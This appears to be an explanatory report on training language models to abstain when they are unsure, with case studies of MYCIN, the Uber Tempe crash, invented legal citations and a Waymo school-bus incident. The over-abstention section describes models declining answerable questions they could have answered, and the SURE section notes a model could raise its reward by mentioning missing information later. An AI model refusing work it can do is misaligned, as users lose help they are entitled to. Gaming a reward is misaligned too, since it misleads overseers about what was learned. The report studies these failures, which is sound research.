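If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it reports 30%, and loses 0.27 if it reports 90%. Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence.

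Unlike fixed credit for "No Answer", this reward depends on the model's own success, so nobody has to label questions as unanswerable. Li and colleagues object that in one such method, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model reports its confidence after answering and reflecting, so a user may wait through a long reply only to learn that it is probably unreliable. An operator could solve this by hiding answers below a confidence threshold, but the threshold works only while the confidence stays calibrated. When Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict its own success on trivia, its calibration was poor on other tasks.

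### Learning from pairs

Li and colleagues taught a model what sound reasoning looks like before any reinforcement learning. They collected pairs of attempted solutions to the same maths problem, and a much larger model labelled one as better, both as good or both as bad. They kept a label only if at least five of eight judgments agreed. They then trained the smaller model on about 70,000 of these comparisons before giving it ordinary maths training. The comparisons included no examples of abstaining.

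The table shows F1 scores for abstention on AbstentionBench when the prompt did not mention abstaining. All the models are versions of Qwen3 that received reinforcement learning on maths.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard maths training | 58.6 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| Rewards for abstaining added | 62.3 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| About 80,000 worked maths solutions | 67.0 | 66.3 | 64.4 |
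| Pairwise comparisons | 64.5 | 66.8 | 66.4 |

Pairwise training beat the standard method at every model size, and at 14 billion parameters it also raised average maths accuracy from 67.2% to 69.4%. But training on a similar volume of ordinary worked solutions produced much of the same gain in abstention, and a larger gain in the smallest model, so some of the benefit may come from extra maths training rather than from comparing solutions. The best 14-billion-parameter model abstained on only 52% of the questions where it should have.

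Li and colleagues conclude that rewards for abstaining work mainly when the prompt invites the model to abstain. In the smallest model trained this way, F1 fell from 74.9 to 62.3 without that invitation. This drop is weak evidence against the rewards, because the standard model's F1 fell slightly more, from 72.5 to 58.6.

Researchers can also pair answerable questions with unanswerable ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* used school maths problems in two versions, one complete and one with a single necessary fact removed. The two are nearly the same in topic and style, so a model has to notice the missing fact to succeed and can't just learn that certain subjects call for abstention.

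### Rewarding shorter reasoning

The same study added a reward for stopping early, based on the observation that reasoning models often detect missing information but continue reasoning. Identifying the gap took at most about the first quarter of their reasoning. In an experiment with 83 people, by contrast, response times showed no clear difference between answerable and unanswerable questions.

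The reward, called SURE, combines accuracy with a deduction for redundant reasoning. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, then

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 5 and correctly abstains. It earns about 0.63 if it continues to sentence 20 and 0.92 if it stops after sentence 6. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but in the experiments the mention generally stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

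The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. The abstract reports an average gain in abstention of 14.7%, while the results section reports a rise in recall of 0.175. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03, and reasoning became 44% shorter. Rewarding accuracy alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 0.02, so SURE's clearest advantage is its shorter reasoning. A plain penalty on length shortened the reasoning further but lowered accuracy by 0.09.

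*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to stop a model early without new training. The researchers monitor the model's reasoning for 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine" and halt it when these phrases become unusually frequent. They set the limit with the conformal method, using only well-posed questions, so that the chance of wrongly halting a similar question stays below a chosen level.

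### When models abstain too much

Li and colleagues measured over-abstention by training models on about 23,000 unanswerable maths problems mixed with 57,000 answerable ones. These models had higher F1 scores for abstention than models trained on pairwise comparisons. But the 14-billion-parameter model answered only 76.7% of the benchmark's answerable questions correctly, compared with 85.2% after pairwise training. When the prompt invited abstention, the figures fell to 68.1% and 84.0%. F1 doesn't directly show this drop in accuracy, because it leaves out how many answerable questions the model answers correctly.

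On separate maths tests, the same model was only about two points less accurate than the pairwise version, so it had probably kept most of its skill and was declining questions it could have answered. It seems to have learned what unanswerable questions look like, but too loosely to exclude many sound ones. A model that had learned its own limits would mostly decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, as GPT-5-mini did. Zhou and colleagues' model that always abstained had learned neither, since it did not distinguish between questions.

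The 3-point loss under SURE suggests that over-abstention can be kept small. Paired questions may have helped, because a model that declines the complete version of a problem as readily as the incomplete version loses half the accuracy reward.

### When the lesson doesn't transfer

Zhou and colleagues did all the training on the easier set of questions about changing facts, but they also tested their models on other kinds of question. The table shows the results on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. This test included 1,531 unanswerable questions.

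| Model and training | Justified abstentions | Unjustified abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, no added training | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| 1.5 billion, imitation of correct replies | 1,052 | 665 |
| 1.5 billion, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| 7 billion, no added training | 193 | 19 |
| 7 billion, imitation of correct replies | 1,062 | 330 |

Training the small model with reinforcement learning on questions about dates improved its abstention on similar questions but almost eliminated it on SQuAD. This drop is much easier to explain if the model learned what unanswerable date questions look like than if it learned to recognize its own limits.

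Some of what the 7-billion-parameter model learned did transfer. SQuAD questions, like its training questions, come with a text that may or may not contain the answer, so the model might have learned to check the text. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test without that format, its justified abstentions rose from 7 to 33 out of 240, but its unjustified ones rose from 44 to 134, so it seems mainly to have become more cautious there.

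Pairwise training transferred better in some respects. Li and colleagues gave their 4-billion-parameter models questions with several retrieved passages, some of which conflicted in ways that could not be resolved. The pairwise model abstained on 35% of these unresolvable questions, compared with 18% for the model trained on extra worked solutions. It was also the most accurate when the passages agreed. But the original model, without added training, abstained on 42% of the unresolvable questions, and none of the training methods improved on that. The SURE study tested new questions from the same two collections used for training, so it offers no evidence about unfamiliar kinds of questions.

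### Incentives or missing evidence

Kalai and colleagues attribute confident errors mainly to incentives. They argue that models can partly detect their own uncertainty, that years of right-or-wrong scoring have trained them to answer anyway, and that better scoring will reverse this. GPT-5-mini's well-aimed abstentions support the first claim. The rapid fall in hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience is consistent with the third, but the models also changed in many other ways that year.

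The opposing view is that no reward can train a model to recognize a boundary that is absent from the training data. Two versions of a model can earn the same reward in training even if one abstains on some new kind of question and the other guesses, just as a threshold and an interval can fit the same training data. The reward then provides no basis for preferring the cautious version. Designers can't fill the gap by listing every kind of bad question in advance. Xie and colleagues make this point about methods that learn from labelled examples, arguing that practitioners cannot easily anticipate how users will phrase ill-posed questions. The collapse on SQuAD is the sort of failure we would expect if this view is right.

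The argument is valid, but it doesn't imply that training will usually produce the reckless version. If a model already has an internal signal for unfamiliar names, a reward can teach it to abstain when that signal is strong, and it may then also abstain on names that weren't in its training. The incentive account is therefore most convincing for missing facts, where such signals exist. It is least convincing when a question seems familiar but depends on something the model has never connected with it, because a higher penalty can't strengthen a signal the model doesn't have.

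In such cases, an outside check may help more than a reward. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names in a question and its supporting documents with invented ones and asks again. The answer should change to match the new names if the documents support it. When the model was relying on memory, the new answers tend not to correspond, and the system abstains. On a test with missing or misleading evidence, this raised GPT-5.1's abstention rate from 5% to 70%, while the system declined under 1% of questions on two ordinary tests. The method needs documents, so it can't help with a question asked without them.

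An experiment could measure how well incentives alone can teach a model to abstain. Developers would train the model under a range of stated penalties for wrong answers, with credit for abstaining on any question it would get wrong, and then test it on kinds of questions absent from the training. They would also make it answer the questions it declined, to count how many it would have gotten right. None of the training experiments described here combines these steps.

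## Failures of deployed systems that assumed the wrong limits

Accident investigations and court records cover some situations that designers did not foresee. The best are detailed enough to trace how a wrong assumption about a system's competence led to a confident error.

### MYCIN and cholera

In the 1970s, researchers built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It recommended antibiotics by applying rules to the patient's symptoms, test results and suspected bacteria. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that MYCIN did better than practising doctors, and as well as specialists, when used as intended. But it never went into regular use, so the error he describes didn't harm a patient.

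If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were over, because cholera kills through loss of fluid. MYCIN's designers had assumed that the doctor would handle everything except the choice of antibiotic. MYCIN's vocabulary covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and treatments, but not illness or death, so it couldn't represent the possibility of a patient dying before the treatment worked, and its recommendation looked like any other.

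MYCIN did recognize a simpler limit, returning "unrecognized response" if a doctor entered a bacterium missing from its vocabulary. Cholera bacteria passed that check because they were in the vocabulary. Checking the site of infection would have caught the error, since MYCIN was built for blood infections and meningitis, not intestinal infections.

Some experts told McCarthy that doctors could safely use MYCIN if somebody kept its database up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it didn't know its own limitations. McCarthy thought its usability depended partly on whether doctors could be trusted to understand the documentation, and he expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea also needed treatment.

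### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's earlier positions.

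| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
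| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's system consistently predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, travelling at about 45 mph. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within the braking limits that Uber had set.

According to an NTSB document quoted by Fortune (2019), the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB's final report adds that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but could still predict that they would cross if it had tracked their movement and consistently labelled them as pedestrians. It never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. The missing provision for jaywalkers therefore explains only part of the failure. The software also lost her earlier positions each time it changed her label, which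 was probably at least as important.

Uber's software had a label for unknown objects, which a classifier that spreads softmax probabilities over known labels lacks. But even after labeling an object unknown, the software made a definite prediction that it would stay where it was, and that prediction was wrong.

The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The supervisor, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck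 Herzberg at 39 mph. The software reported no sensor or system failure at any point in the trip.

Uber had assumed that the supervisor would catch whatever the software missed. A rule to slow down when an object's label kept changing could have reduced the car's speed well before the emergency, even if the software never identified the object. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Fortune reports Uber's estimate that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The estimate doesn't show how often the revised software brakes unnecessarily.

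### Invented court decisions

Lawyers have repeatedly filed documents citing court decisions that a language model invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such filings. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

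In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to every judge falsely named on an invented opinion. He imposed the sanctions largely because the lawyers had defended the material instead of promptly correcting the record.

The lawyers treated ChatGPT as if it looked up decisions, but at that time it composed citations the same way it composed any other text. Its output looked like ordinary legal research, and even the invented opinions contained citations. Searching for each case in a full database of federal decisions would have exposed the error, because a published decision missing from such a database almost certainly doesn't exist. The lawyers had only a limited research subscription, so a search that found nothing could have meant that the case was invented or that their subscription didn't cover it. Asking ChatGPT for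 the full opinions couldn't settle the question, because ChatGPT had also produced the citations.

The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes a more recent case, in which a brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The defence lawyer had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other material from the trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". The state's supreme court fined him $5,000. Because he had supplied a record of the trial, a lack of information alone can't explain the invented testimony. The way to catch it was to compare the brief with that record; a search of published decisions would not have helped.

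### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Passing a query to a person helps only if the person answers correctly. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to wait. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

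The car was right to stop and send that query to a remote assistant, but Waymo was wrong to assume that one person's answer was enough to proceed. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any answer that allows a car to pass a possible school bus, or keep the car stopped until the bus moves off. Either rule would sometimes delay a car needlessly, but a short delay is much less harmful than hitting a child. The NTSB has not published the car's own estimate of whether the signals were active, so it is unclear whether the software could have detected a conflict with the assistant's answer.

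Waymo had already tried to fix how its cars behaved around school buses. In December 2025 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, and it told regulators that it had finished updating their software on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident in Austin. A software update may not help much when a person gives the car a wrong answer.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has since opened a review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarizes the regulator's filing, which dates most of the known incidents to after the update. The period after the update was probably much longer than the period before it, and the total number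 of incidents is not public, so this doesn't establish that the update failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

### Declaring an operating range in advance

Engineers of automated vehicles try to prevent such failures by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to drive. Under the US federal policy that introduced the term in 2016, a domain should specify speeds, types of road, geographic area and environmental conditions such as weather. Waymo describes its cars as "Level 4", meaning they need no human driver but operate only within a restricted area or set of conditions.

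To enforce a domain, the software measures each condition and compares it with the declared limit. If the vehicle is about to leave the domain, the software hands control to a person or stops the vehicle. Uber allowed its test cars to drive at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads but not highways, in any lighting, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The NTSB found that the software enforced the map. Supervisors could not switch on the automated system away from a mapped route. When the car was about to leave the mapped area, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car if nobody took over. Supervisors were responsible for checking the weather.

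These checks worked as designed in Tempe but didn't prevent the crash. The car was on a mapped route, the road was dry, and its speed was within the limit. A declared domain works like a completeness statement in a database, because it treats the listed conditions as the only ones that matter. The software can detect that a car has left the map, but it has no way to detect that the designers omitted a hazard from the list.

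The city had anticipated this hazard and put up signs telling pedestrians not to cross at the median, where a brick pattern looked like a path. It later counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet of the road, although a nearby musical event may have raised the number. Uber's engineers could have learned about the hazard by watching the road as well as mapping it.

Adding "no people crossing away from crosswalks" to the domain would not have been enough. A car can measure its speed and position accurately, but to check this condition it must recognize a person and predict where they are going, the same tasks the software failed at.

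Speed and lighting are easier to check, but a check works only if the manufacturer sets a limit. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) examines two 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Both cars were travelling at over 70 mph at night when they hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars' systems braked. The NTSB concluded that this combination of speed, darkness and a stationary vehicle was probably more than the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle, yet the hands-free mode stayed on.

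Ford relied on the driver to handle what the system could not. The driver in the first crash was distracted by the car's display screen, and the driver in the second was impaired by drugs or alcohol and probably using a phone. A camera monitored where they were looking, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer for its distraction alert. The second car was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. At the legal speed, its collision avoidance system would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the force of the crash. The NTSB has since recommended federal guidelines that cover maximum operating speeds for such systems and call for automatic emergency braking to stay on while they are in use.

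### Why cases do not give an error rate

A good case record can show how an error happened. The log from Tempe, for example, records the software's labels and predictions changing several times within a few seconds. But calculating the error rate also requires knowing how many times the system could have made the same error, which case records rarely include.

Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most entries require a court to have found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so it misses inventions that nobody noticed or that lawyers removed before filing. It also doesn't count how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered, but the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &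 Fake Citations Tracker*, considers them a significant problem, and the counts alone aren't enough to decide between these views.

People representing themselves account for 64% of Lee's 100 entries, and lawyers for 18%. Lee warns against reading these figures as error rates, and some of the entries are only suspected cases. We can't tell which group makes more mistakes per filing without knowing how many people in each group use AI.

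Trends are uncertain too. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, which is plausible, but some of it may come from delays in finding cases. His database grew by 879 entries between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of its 2026 cases date from after 17 May. The other 175 or so new entries were probably older cases added late, so the counts for the latest quarters may rise as well.

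Studies that start from a defined set of questions or documents can estimate how often hallucinations appear. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time, even though they retrieved documents before answering. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone. That is at least 0.13% of that year's references, and probably more, because the 111 million include references from other years. This share differs from a language model's error rate because authors found many of the references without AI and presumably caught some inventions before posting their papers.

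Failures are also more likely to be reported than correct abstentions. The school bus in Austin had cameras that record vehicles failing to stop for it, but not a car that stops, asks a remote assistant, gets the right answer and waits. Similarly, a court has no reason to issue a decision about a chatbot that told a lawyer it could find no precedent. Even serious failures can go unrecorded. The NTSB found that Ford's data system did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag opening, and that federal data on crashes involving partial automation are probably incomplete.

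This bias also makes it hard to judge a proposed remedy. The Tempe crash suggests a rule that the car should slow down whenever an object's label keeps changing. Uber would have had to run that rule on recordings of ordinary trips to find out how often the car would slow for a harmless object. For the Austin incident, we don't know how many questions about school buses Waymo's cars have sent to remote assistants, or how many of the answers were wrong.
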